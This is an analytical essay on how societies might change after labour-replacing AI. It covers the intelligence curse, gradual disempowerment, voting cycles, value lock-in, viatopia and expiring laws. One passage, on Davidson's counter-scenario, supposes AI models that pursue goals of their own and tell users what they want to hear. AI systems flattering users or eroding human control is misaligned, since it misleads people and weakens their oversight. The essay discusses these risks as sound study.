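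Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals. A rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from such resources, can pay its army without taxing its citizens, so it may neglect them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies grew to resemble oil's share in those two countries, they would see it as a sign that the curse had begun.

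But rentier states do not all behave alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who took power in the 1970s. Of every thousand children born in Oman, 159 died young in 1971 and only 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the number fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, argue that rulers spend on welfare when they feel threatened. Oman's sultan was fighting Marxist rebels in Dhofar province when he began to build schools and clinics.

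This comparison both supports and weakens Laine's case. Oman's government provided clinics even though its oil income did not depend on most Omanis, so a government can look after people whose labour it does not need. But the rebels could threaten the sultan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian governments have needed human soldiers and police, whom AI could also replace. A ruler with automated security forces would have less to fear from a rebellion than the sultan did.

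Elections and courts might protect people without the threat of force. Norway is the usual example. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This evidence suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in where a country's money comes from.

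Norway is not a good test of the case that worries Laine, though, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes, and employers would quickly feel the effects if they all stopped working. Nobody has seen a democracy whose citizens contributed almost nothing to production. Laine also notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, and that democratic governments would have to compete with governments that spent less on their people and more on AI.

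AI could also weaken governments. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe freedom as depending on a balance between a state strong enough to govern and a society strong enough to restrain it. AGI could upset that balance through mass surveillance, or by letting companies and other groups do so much for themselves that the state loses its authority. In the second case, a government might need popular support more than it does now, because it would have private rivals. That would give citizens some leverage even if nobody needed their labour, although their support might do little to protect the government against a company that no longer obeyed it.

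### Who could still rise

Laine considers six ways people without money or office have changed the world. He expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end first, because AI improves quickly wherever a computer can check the answer. Business may remain open to people for longer. AI makes it easier to start a company today, and founders would keep a role as long as AI still needed someone to direct it. Once investors could pay for AI to run the whole company, they would have little reason to look for a founder.

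Thinkers such as John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek influenced politics more through their way of seeing the world than through technical results. This role could be harder for AI to take over, because no computer can check a moral judgement. But Laine suspects that these thinkers' ideas spread so far partly because brilliant people were rare, and that nobody would stand out if AI could produce thousands of well-argued philosophies a day. He expects founders of new religions to face the same difficulty, while rising within an existing church would be more like rising in politics.

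Outsiders have not been able to rise to power through war since Napoleon, because modern armies need a huge industrial base. AI might change this if cheap drones and clever tactics let a small force beat a large one. It could also make coups easier, since a general with an automated army would not have to win over thousands of soldiers. Or it could make them harder, since a government could program the army's software to limit who can give orders. Laine doubts that either war or a coup would bring welcome change.

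Laine thinks politics would be least affected. Most people probably want a human to represent them, and politicians can write rules that protect their own jobs. AI might even help outsiders by making campaigns cheaper, unless only established parties could afford the best persuasive systems. He adds that ambitious people may do better at office politics than at elections. If AI employees supplied all the expertise in a large company, the person best at winning internal struggles could end up running it without knowing much about its work.

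If politics stays open, the conclusion that society would become static is weaker, because a parliament can change who owns AI and so reopen some of the other routes. Laine answers that large reductions in inequality have rarely come about by choice. He relies on the historian Walter Scheidel, who concluded in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that the large reductions all followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. But smaller reductions have happened peacefully. Rising wages for less educated workers and cash payments to poor families helped reduce income inequality in most of Latin America between about 2000 and 2012. Cash payments could still reduce inequality after AI replaces labour, though wages would no longer help.

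Laine also allows for an exception. People without jobs would have more time for politics, and AI might help them organise. In 2026, American voters blocked data centres in nearly every town where the question was on the ballot. Those voters still had jobs, so we can't infer from the results how well votes would work once labour has lost its value. The results do show that people with little capital can obstruct some of the richest companies in the world.

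In Laine's best case, the future resembles a much richer and less equal Norway. Everyone lives well, but ambitious people can only compete for status among their friends. Someone of high rank would explain it by an uncle who once worked at OpenAI, much as a medieval nobleman might have cited an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field.

### Losses that feed one another

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that whichever institutions stayed healthy would repair the rest, for example by a parliament taxing AI companies to support people who have lost their wages. They argue that people steer economies, governments and cultures deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because none of these systems has been able to run without them. In the United States, for example, households account for about 70% of spending, and wages for about 60% of income. Companies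 serve people who have money to spend, and most people have it because they work.

Influence in one area can damage another as easily as protect it. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise fund politicians and advertising that made it easier to replace workers, and so increase their profits further.

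Solving a problem in one part of society can create one in another. If the state pays every citizen a dividend from AI profits, people are protected from destitution but depend on the state. Angry taxpayers can make a government's revenue harder to collect, but people who live on a dividend don't have that leverage, and the government could try to silence them by threatening to stop the payments. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI by regulating what they read would gain power over what they believed.

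Carvalho describes another cycle, in which people lose the skills that might have kept them useful. DeepMind's first AlphaCode program did about as well as the median entrant in programming contests, and its successor beat 85% of them. A student who reads this may decide not to learn to program. If enough students decide the same, the program could beat 95% of the next group of entrants without having improved, which gives employers another reason to use it. Some people would go on learning for pleasure or pride, as chess players did after computers overtook them, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to preserve skills across a whole economy.

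Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in two ways. People might keep a comfortable income while their influence shrank to almost nothing. Or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to afford food. Either outcome could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power and no official planned it.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risks, disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he offers as rough notes. He argues that the end of wages would not send income to machines, because people own the machines. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies would keep those wages low, and governments could tax them heavily. As long as people had most of the money, their spending would also determine which films, ideas and companions were profitable for AI companies to produce.

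Davidson mainly doubts that everyone would lose power. A few dozen people lead the governments of the United States and China and the main AI companies. If their AI systems were honest and did what they asked, the systems would warn them that they would soon lose everything if they kept competing, and such a small group could probably agree to stop. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI systems behave as intended is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by systems that don't behave as intended.

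Most of this reassurance applies to the few dozen. Davidson himself finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while owners and officials kept theirs. The elite would not need to stage a coup, because they could let markets and culture take their course. It makes little difference to a former clerk who wants to change her society whether the power she lost went to a machine or to its owner.

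Davidson also asks whether people could deal with these problems as they appeared. Unlike a coup, a gradual loss gives warning, and by then people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. If everyone stood to lose, everyone would want a solution. This is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but it is less persuasive if some people are gaining, since they would have the most power and the least reason to act. Parliament took decades to shorten the working day in cotton mills, although anyone could see the harm and the workers could strike. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect people to notice the problem, but to find that the companies causing it already influence the government and the media they would need to solve it.

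Davidson then makes the best case he can against his own view, and finds it stronger than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models. The models do not seek power, but they have some goals of their own and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Anyone who hands more decisions to AI gets ahead of others, but each handover leaves people as a whole with slightly less control. Those who get ahead adopt beliefs that excuse giving up control, such as that AI systems deserve a share of the world, or that the distant future is not worth worrying about. They also prefer advisers who play down the danger. The few who object fall behind because they use AI less.

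Davidson's scenario requires AI systems to stay slightly unreliable for years. He thinks this may not last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on making AI more trustworthy, and systems that were already nearly trustworthy might succeed.

### What Laine says he meant

Laine meant his essay to be about power, ambition and a society's ability to keep changing, but about a year after it appeared he complained that readers had mostly discussed other things. Many took it as advice to save as much money as possible before AGI, although he had written that he would be sad if it led anyone to a job in finance. Others argued about how bad inequality between people would be. He thought a title with less emphasis on capital might have prevented the confusion.

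He also argued that the longer a set of rules lasts, the better people become at exploiting its quirks, as when officials learn to meet a target without doing the work the target was meant to measure. In the past, a society that decayed far enough collapsed or fell to invaders, who brought different rules. An economy run by AI might keep producing food and weapons however badly the society's politics and culture decayed, so the decay could continue indefinitely. This is speculative, but if it is right, lock-in would be possible even under rules that almost everyone had come to dislike.

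Laine admits that he cannot settle two questions on which his case depends. One is how far modern governments treat people well because governments that did so grew richer and stronger than their rivals. The history of the vote in Britain and the record of oil states suggest that this competition matters a good deal. But countries with similar incomes and needs for labour have treated their people very differently, so other things probably matter too.

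In explaining what keeps a culture changing, Laine puts great weight on people who start with little and achieve something extraordinary, and AI might well make them rarer in business and science. But some changes in norms have depended on people like the Quaker Benjamin Lay, who needed courage more than exceptional talent. He could still have shamed his fellow Quakers in person even if an AI model had written better pamphlets than his.

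## Why the direction of a whole society is hard to steer

Shortly before he died, Benjamin Lay heard that the Quakers of Philadelphia had decided in 1758 to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. He also gave up meat and tea on principle, but few other Quakers followed him in that.

Many people can each change something about their society, but nobody can choose the combined result. Some individuals can still have great influence, and some outcomes can be far more likely than others. Suppose a coalition in a country with labour-replacing AI wins a dividend of 1,000 a month. Landlords in the capital raise rents by 300, a founder opens workshops in cheaper towns, and young families move there. Ten years later the capital is closing its schools for lack of children, an outcome nobody chose.

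A future can be predictable and still hard to control. Demographers know roughly how many 70-year-olds a country will have in 2050, and its government can do little to change that number. Conversely, a parliament can decide whether to allow driverless taxis without being able to predict where people will then want to live. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the consequences of AI impossible to predict but advises studying them as they happen, which would at least let people correct some mistakes.

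Trying to steer a society can still be worthwhile despite both difficulties. If a campaign costs 1 million and raises the chance of a reform worth 1 billion from 30% to 31%, it is worth 10 million on average, although it will probably make no difference. But it is hard to know whether the campaign raises the chance at all. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the long-run future deserves about as much effort as preventing catastrophes. He thinks the strongest argument against his view is that nobody may be able to make progress on it.

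### Knowledge that no office can collect

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner could never gather the knowledge an economy runs on. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter to the planner's decision. Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

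AI could bring much more of this knowledge into use. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that bargains for them based on their preferences. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that neighbours could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were easy. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child might charge diesel trucks a fee to enter the street, and each truck's agent would pay or choose another route. A neighbour in labour would pass for free. If a factory's owner wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree on a joint price almost instantly.

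Even if AI agents did help millions of people make deals, nobody would choose the combined result. Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, would count that as an advantage, since he wants an alternative to central planning. He concedes that agents cannot decide who starts with which rights, such as a right to pollute or to clean air. They also cannot stop a ruler from breaking a deal, or bargain with someone who wants to release a pathogen.

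Some of the knowledge needed to steer a society does not exist until people act. A man who has worked for forty years may not know whether he would enjoy life without a job until he has tried it for a year, and by then he may want something different. Krier expects an AI agent to keep learning about its owner but never to understand him perfectly. The models that agents run on may also go out of date, because companies retrain the largest ones only at long intervals, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out.

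But a government can set a direction without knowing everything. In early 1942 the United States stopped making cars for civilians and converted the factories to make tanks and aircraft. Officials set the goal and paid for it, and the manufacturers used their own knowledge to meet it. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against planning every detail than against pursuing one broad aim. Nearly everyone shared the aim of winning the war, though, and a country deciding how people should live once AI does the work would probably have no such agreement.

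### People respond to rules

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) lists several reasons why deliberate action has unintended results. Two are ignorance and error. Another is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Merton's example was Karl Marx, who predicted that workers would grow poorer under capitalism. His prediction helped persuade workers to organise, which slowed the process he had described. If Laine's essay on labour-replacing AI has a similar effect, its forecast might fail partly because people believed it.

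In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas applied a related idea to government forecasts. Data record how people behaved under past policies, so a pattern in the data may disappear when a government tries to use it. For example, in the decades after the Second World War, unemployment was often low when inflation was high. But if a government kept inflation high to create jobs, workers would come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and employers would lose their reason to hire more people.

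Trials of a basic income have the same weakness. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. People who know the payments will stop have good reason to keep their jobs, so the trial is a poor guide to the effects of a permanent dividend for everybody. It is an even poorer guide to a country where few jobs remain.

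AI companies can plan around the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in the American state laws. Suppose a company has planned a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but wants to avoid the heaviest duties. It could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁶ and accept a slightly weaker model. It could train a smaller model and have it use more computation on each question after release, since the threshold doesn't count computation used to answer customers. It could also train its model on the answers of another company's stronger model, so that much of the computation behind its model's abilities counts toward the other company's total.

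Waiting might also work. Researchers connected with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 7 × 10²⁶ operations today would need less than 0.9 × 10²⁶ in two years. The law would no longer cover a model that strong, even if nobody had tried to avoid it.

Legislators can respond. California's law counts computation that a developer uses to modify a model after the first training run, and it requires a state department to review the definitions every year. But each correction takes time. In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then cut the link speed of one chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower version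 in China. The government closed this loophole a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on a similar chip, the H800.

These responses rarely cancel a rule, and some rules leave little room for them. After the United States took lead out of petrol and paint, the average level of lead in children's blood fell by more than 90%. Those rules applied directly to the harmful substance, whereas training computation is only a stand-in for danger, so a company can use less of it and still build a dangerous model. A law that required safety tests of any model with certain abilities would be harder to avoid, but someone would first have to measure those abilities reliably.

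### Majorities that go in circles

A society may not have one consistent aim even if everyone is well informed and obeys the law. Suppose three voters must choose between using the income from AI to pay a dividend, create public jobs or cut taxes, and they rank the options differently.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former clerk | Dividend | Public jobs | Tax cut |
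| Builder | Public jobs | Tax cut | Dividend |
| Shopkeeper | Tax cut | Dividend | Public jobs |

A clerk, a builder and a shopkeeper are voting on three options: a dividend, public jobs and a tax cut. The clerk and the shopkeeper prefer the dividend to public jobs. The clerk and the builder prefer public jobs to the tax cut, and the builder and the shopkeeper prefer the tax cut to the dividend. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no consistent preference. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. If the first vote is between public jobs and the tax cut, public jobs win and then lose to the dividend. A chairman who prefers the tax cut would start with the dividend against public jobs, because the dividend would win and then lose to the tax cut.

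Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models*, studied voters who disagree about two or more things at once, such as the size of the dividend and the limit on private ownership of AI. He showed that someone who controls the agenda can lead them from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes, unless their positions happen to balance in a very unusual way.

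When voters are dividing money, this can happen in two majority votes. Suppose the three voters share 90 equally, and the shopkeeper controls the agenda. He first proposes giving the clerk nothing, the builder 50 and himself 40, and the builder votes with him. He then proposes giving the clerk 1, the builder nothing and himself 89. The clerk prefers 1 to nothing, so this passes too. The shopkeeper then ends the meeting, having raised his share from 30 to 89.

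The builder would reject the first offer if he saw the second one coming. Parliaments also have rules about who may propose what, and one member rarely controls the agenda for long. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if people disagree only about how much of one thing they want, such as the level of a tax, the middle voter's choice usually beats every alternative. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the best-known historical claims of voting cycles, including several of Riker's, and argued that nearly all were mistaken.

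Cycles are therefore probably less common than the theorem might suggest. But procedure still affects the result when several issues come up together, and AI would raise many at once. Krier imagines agents that take part in politics continuously on their owners' behalf. Such agents might find a new majority against each decision within seconds, which could make cycles more frequent, though nobody has tested this.

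### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

History happens only once, so nobody can check whether a real society would end up in the same place if the same people started again from the same point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several small histories instead. They ran two experiments between October 2004 and March 2005 with 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans who came from Bolt, a website popular with teenagers. Visitors saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands and could play any song, rate it and then download it free.

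In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds" at random, with about 700 people in each, according to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues. They also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world. The first experiment showed the songs in random order. The second put the most downloaded song at the top of the list, which made its popularity much easier to notice.

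People took notice of the numbers. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that people in the first experiment had about a 20% chance of playing the song that was then most popular and a 7% chance of playing an average one. In the second experiment, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

Social influence made success more unequal. Salganik and Watts measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment, and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Among people in the second experiment who could not see the download counts, it was 0.19.

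Success also became less predictable. Songs' shares of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that could not see the counts. The differences between worlds were about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, although that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among listeners who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well.

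Later work suggests some limits to the role of chance. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants and found similar inequality but apparently less unpredictability. They suspect this was because these participants played about twice as many songs, so good ones were less likely to go unnoticed. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the two researchers reversed the popularity figures partway through the experiment. Many songs that had only seemed popular became popular, but the best songs recovered in time, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Someone who controlled the figures could therefore greatly change which songs became popular, but could not fully control the outcome.

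The experiment does not show that politics is equally open to chance. Downloading a song cost nothing and imposed nothing on anyone else. The songs had no parties to defend them, and the winner did not become law. People in politics can also negotiate, spend money on publicity and change the rules. What the experiment does show is that knowing everyone's separate preferences may not be enough to predict what they will do together. (Granovetter's rioters illustrated the same problem in theory.)

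For *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans about 20 statements on which few people had firm opinions. They divided the participants into ten separate groups, or "worlds", and in eight of these, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far. In the first of two experiments, the party more likely to agree differed between worlds on 13 of the 20 statements. The first ten people's answers predicted the eventual split between the parties much better than the answers of people who couldn't see how either party had answered. In one world, Democrats supported a statement about robot lawyers while Republicans opposed it.

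Social influence was weaker in the second experiment, which asked participants to explain and predict their party's view before giving their own. Macy and colleagues also accept that religion and ideology shape opinion on long-standing disputes such as abortion. Their result applies best to new questions, and many questions about AI are still new. If a few early speakers happen to take a position, it could become their party's position for years. Those speakers might have a great deal of influence but could not easily tell at the time, and later speakers would find the partisan split harder to change.

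### When steering has worked

Governments have sometimes changed the world roughly as they intended. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty restricts. In a 2022 assessment backed by the United Nations, scientists expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

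The negotiators had several advantages. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell substitutes. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost even if other countries did nothing, so this was not the usual collective action problem. Treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also check compliance by testing the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

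Even the Montreal Protocol, which succeeded in phasing out CFCs, had an unintended effect. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce HFCs too.

Japan's post-war constitution is a success of a different kind. In February 1946 about two dozen members of the American occupation staff drafted it in little more than a week. Beate Sirota, who was 22, wrote the draft clauses on women's rights. The Japanese parliament made changes, including a right to a minimum standard of living, and the constitution took effect in 1947. Japan then went more than 75 years without amending it.

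When the United States occupied Japan after the Second World War, it had an army in the country, and defeat had discredited many of the leaders who would have resisted. The Americans also had support among the Japanese, some of whom had already published a liberal draft constitution that the occupiers studied. Force alone would not have been enough. The United States had an army in Iraq too when it tried to rebuild the government there after the 2003 invasion, with much worse results.

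The Americans did not keep control of the constitution they had written for Japan. Article 9 renounces war and says that Japan will never maintain armed forces. Four years after drafting it, during the Korean War, the United States wanted Japan to rearm. Japan now has a large and modern military under the same text, which its governments have reinterpreted to allow self-defence.

AI policy has one advantage that the Montreal Protocol also had, which is that only a few companies make the products in question, here the strongest models and the most advanced chips. But those companies have no substitute product that would earn them similar profits without the risks. There is no test for what a data centre is training that is as simple as sampling the air for a banned gas, and the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* called for do not yet exist. Governments also disagree about which harms they most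 want to prevent, and nobody has the authority over the United States and China that the occupiers had over Japan.

Both successes were also narrower than steering a whole society. The treaty removed a class of chemicals, and Japan's constitution set the rules of its government. The people who drafted that constitution did not plan the country's economic boom or its low birth rate. A treaty on dangerous AI models could succeed in the same way and still leave open how people would live without jobs.

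### Does influence fade or last?

Many people who think about the very distant future expect most effects of what we do now to fade. Later generations revise laws, forget reformers and face events that nobody foresaw. If each generation kept 80% of a reform's effect, only about 11% would remain after ten generations. People who hold this view often make an exception for human extinction, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

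MacAskill disputes this view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful part of civilisation's future, and that predictably make that future better or worse. He accepts that societies have always been in flux, but compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. He thinks societies have kept changing largely because rulers die, cannot fix their successors' values, and face inventions and rivals they don't control, and that advanced AI could remove each of these causes.

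A dominant government could, for example, train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and put it in charge of automated police and soldiers. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident would destroy them all. Later versions might drift from their original goals, so officials could reload the first copy to check those versions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

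If medicine ended ageing, the same rulers could also stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who filled the army and the police with digital copies of himself. People who preferred to die could still pass on their values by designing the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that came after them. A religious believer could alter his own mind so that he could never doubt, and if he held power, his unchangeable beliefs would affect everyone else.

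Other developments would reduce the number of shocks that could upset such plans. A civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face no disruptive new technology, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals. Even with several powers, borders could become permanent if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this might happen in space, where the first groups to settle distant stars could keep them forever.

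A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for 10 years might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. Whether it could last forever depends on how the risk of falling changes from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years, but zero chance of lasting forever. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if rulers become safer faster than new threats appear.

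History only partly supports MacAskill's view. One of his examples is the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Catharism had disappeared permanently from Europe by 1350. But the Church found it much harder to preserve its own values, and the religious unity it had fought for ended in the sixteenth century, when many people in the same region became Protestants. The Pope had no AGI, as MacAskill would point out, so we can't learn from the past how well an AGI would preserve a society's values.

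In his Forethought essay, MacAskill roughly estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He is not confident that the events he describes will happen. His estimate is a judgement, and most of his mechanisms need technology that nobody has built. The wash-out view has much more historical evidence behind it, but all of that evidence comes from societies whose rulers grew old and needed other people to obey them.

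Lasting influence is not necessarily intended. If a small early lead can decide which song becomes a hit, an accident could also decide which rules an AGI ends up enforcing, and its effects would last as long as those of a plan. The mechanisms MacAskill describes could even let someone choose a society's overall direction. A ruler whose subjects could not resist, leave or raise children with different values would face few of the obstacles that have frustrated planners so far.

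## Ways to influence the outcome without a fixed plan

Most people who want life after AGI to go well will never run a world government, and many would not trust anyone who did. In his essay on labour-replacing AI, Rudolf Laine complained that thinking about this future is too "solutionist". He caricatured the attitude as a plan to solve morality and AI, work out the best possible structure, fill the universe with it and stop, though he granted that the leading thinkers are subtler than this. He wanted a society that individuals could still change, but said he didn't know how to preserve one.

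### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

Utopianism is the view that we should work out the ideal final state of society and steer towards it. MacAskill objects in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that people in every generation have been sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants have found their mistakes obvious. Plato's ideal city, for example, censored its poets and used a rigged lottery to decide who should have children together.

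Protopianism, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, means solving the most urgent problems one by one, with no final state in mind. Karl Popper defended an earlier version, "piecemeal social engineering", in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought that people agree more easily about what is making them suffer than about what would be ideal, and that reformers learn more from small changes. Reformers who rebuild a whole society at once cannot tell which change had which effect, and they are likely to silence the critics who could have told them.

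A viatopia is an intermediate state from which a society is on track to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to high ground that lost walkers climb before they choose a direction. He borrows from John Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that a rational person wants whatever else she wants, and suggests a similar list for societies:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
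- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

A viatopia would also need to be able to control its direction. MacAskill suggests that it should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win. Its decision-making should help people get what they value, and the society should be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

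One objection is that piecemeal reformers already pursue nearly everything on this list, so the two approaches would recommend the same actions. MacAskill answers that many enormous problems will arrive at once during the transition, and a reformer without a larger aim cannot rank them. She would not know, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to allow time for wiser decisions.

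The approaches differ when a quick gain would close off later choices. If a company offered a poor country free electricity for twenty years in exchange for permanent control of its grid, someone who looked only at the most urgent problem might accept. Popper probably wouldn't, because he cared about being able to correct mistakes. Viatopia therefore seems to add less to Popper's view than to the short-sighted version that MacAskill criticises. It also involves a mild form of lock-in itself, because it relies on arrangements that nobody can easily overturn.

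Governments could try to plan even less by relying on markets, breaking up monopolies, taxing pollution and letting the future emerge from what people buy. In economic theory, a perfectly working market guarantees only that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That can be true even if one man owns everything and eight billion people are destitute. A good outcome would therefore depend mostly on redistribution, and someone would still have to decide how much.

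### Agreement and trade

Even a society that reached a viatopia would have to choose where to go next. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) argues that people are unlikely to come to agree on what is good and act on it, even with time, safety and excellent advice. The paper assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people who nearly agreed could still miss that range.

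People with very different values now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of both, disagreements would grow. Someone who cares only about pleasure might turn himself into a being in constant bliss with hardly any wishes, which might horrify someone who thinks a good life means fulfilling one's wishes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles, small differences in direction will have taken them far apart.

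Past moral progress does not reassure Moorhouse and MacAskill much. Modern people naturally approve of the process that produced their own values. That process may also have depended on economies that needed free and educated workers, and AI that replaces labour would end that need. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and striking, but chickens cannot protest or strike, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

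Excellent AI advice might not help either, because people can choose not to follow it. A man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that after years of moral reflection he would give the money to strangers instead, and still buy the present. Wealth has not made people very generous so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount.

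They also think the nature of morality gives little reason for hope. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If there is none, nothing in particular would draw different people to the same view.

This matters more when few outcomes are nearly as good as the best one. A country deciding how to support former clerks does not need a shared theory of pleasure, because many policies could come close to the best. The argument is stronger for decisions about what to do with whole galaxies.

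Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people who continue to disagree. As an invented example, suppose a country has 10 coastal districts and 90 desert ones, and gives half of each kind to townspeople and half to hermits. The townspeople value each coastal district at 9 and each desert district at 0.1, so their share is worth 49.5 to them. The hermits value every district at 1, so theirs is worth 50. If the townspeople swap all their desert districts for the hermits' coastal ones, each group has land it values at 90, which is at least nine-tenths of the value it would get from owning the whole country.

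The swap works because the groups want different things. If both valued every district equally and wanted to use the districts in incompatible ways, no swap would help. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two groups who worship different gods may therefore have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

They see several ways trade could fail. If only a few people hold power, most values will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could ban something that a minority treasures, even if the majority cares little about it. They worry most about threats. For example, someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover handed over her property. Superintelligent AI might make contracts unbreakable, which would help honest traders, but it might also help extortionists make believable threats.

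Trade also gives people influence in proportion to what they own. A former clerk with no property and no vote would have nothing to trade, however good her values were.

### Rules that expire

If people may disagree for a long time, one precaution is to avoid permanent decisions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless someone renews them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill adds that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing, since twenty years might be far too long if AI sped up events.

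Expiry dates can also help people reach an agreement. Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent terms in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. MacAskill thinks other countries joined the US-led project partly because the first terms were temporary. He would use the same approach for the rights of AI systems and for any international project to build AGI. Expiry dates would also partly answer Dean Ball's objection that early regulation is hard to undo.

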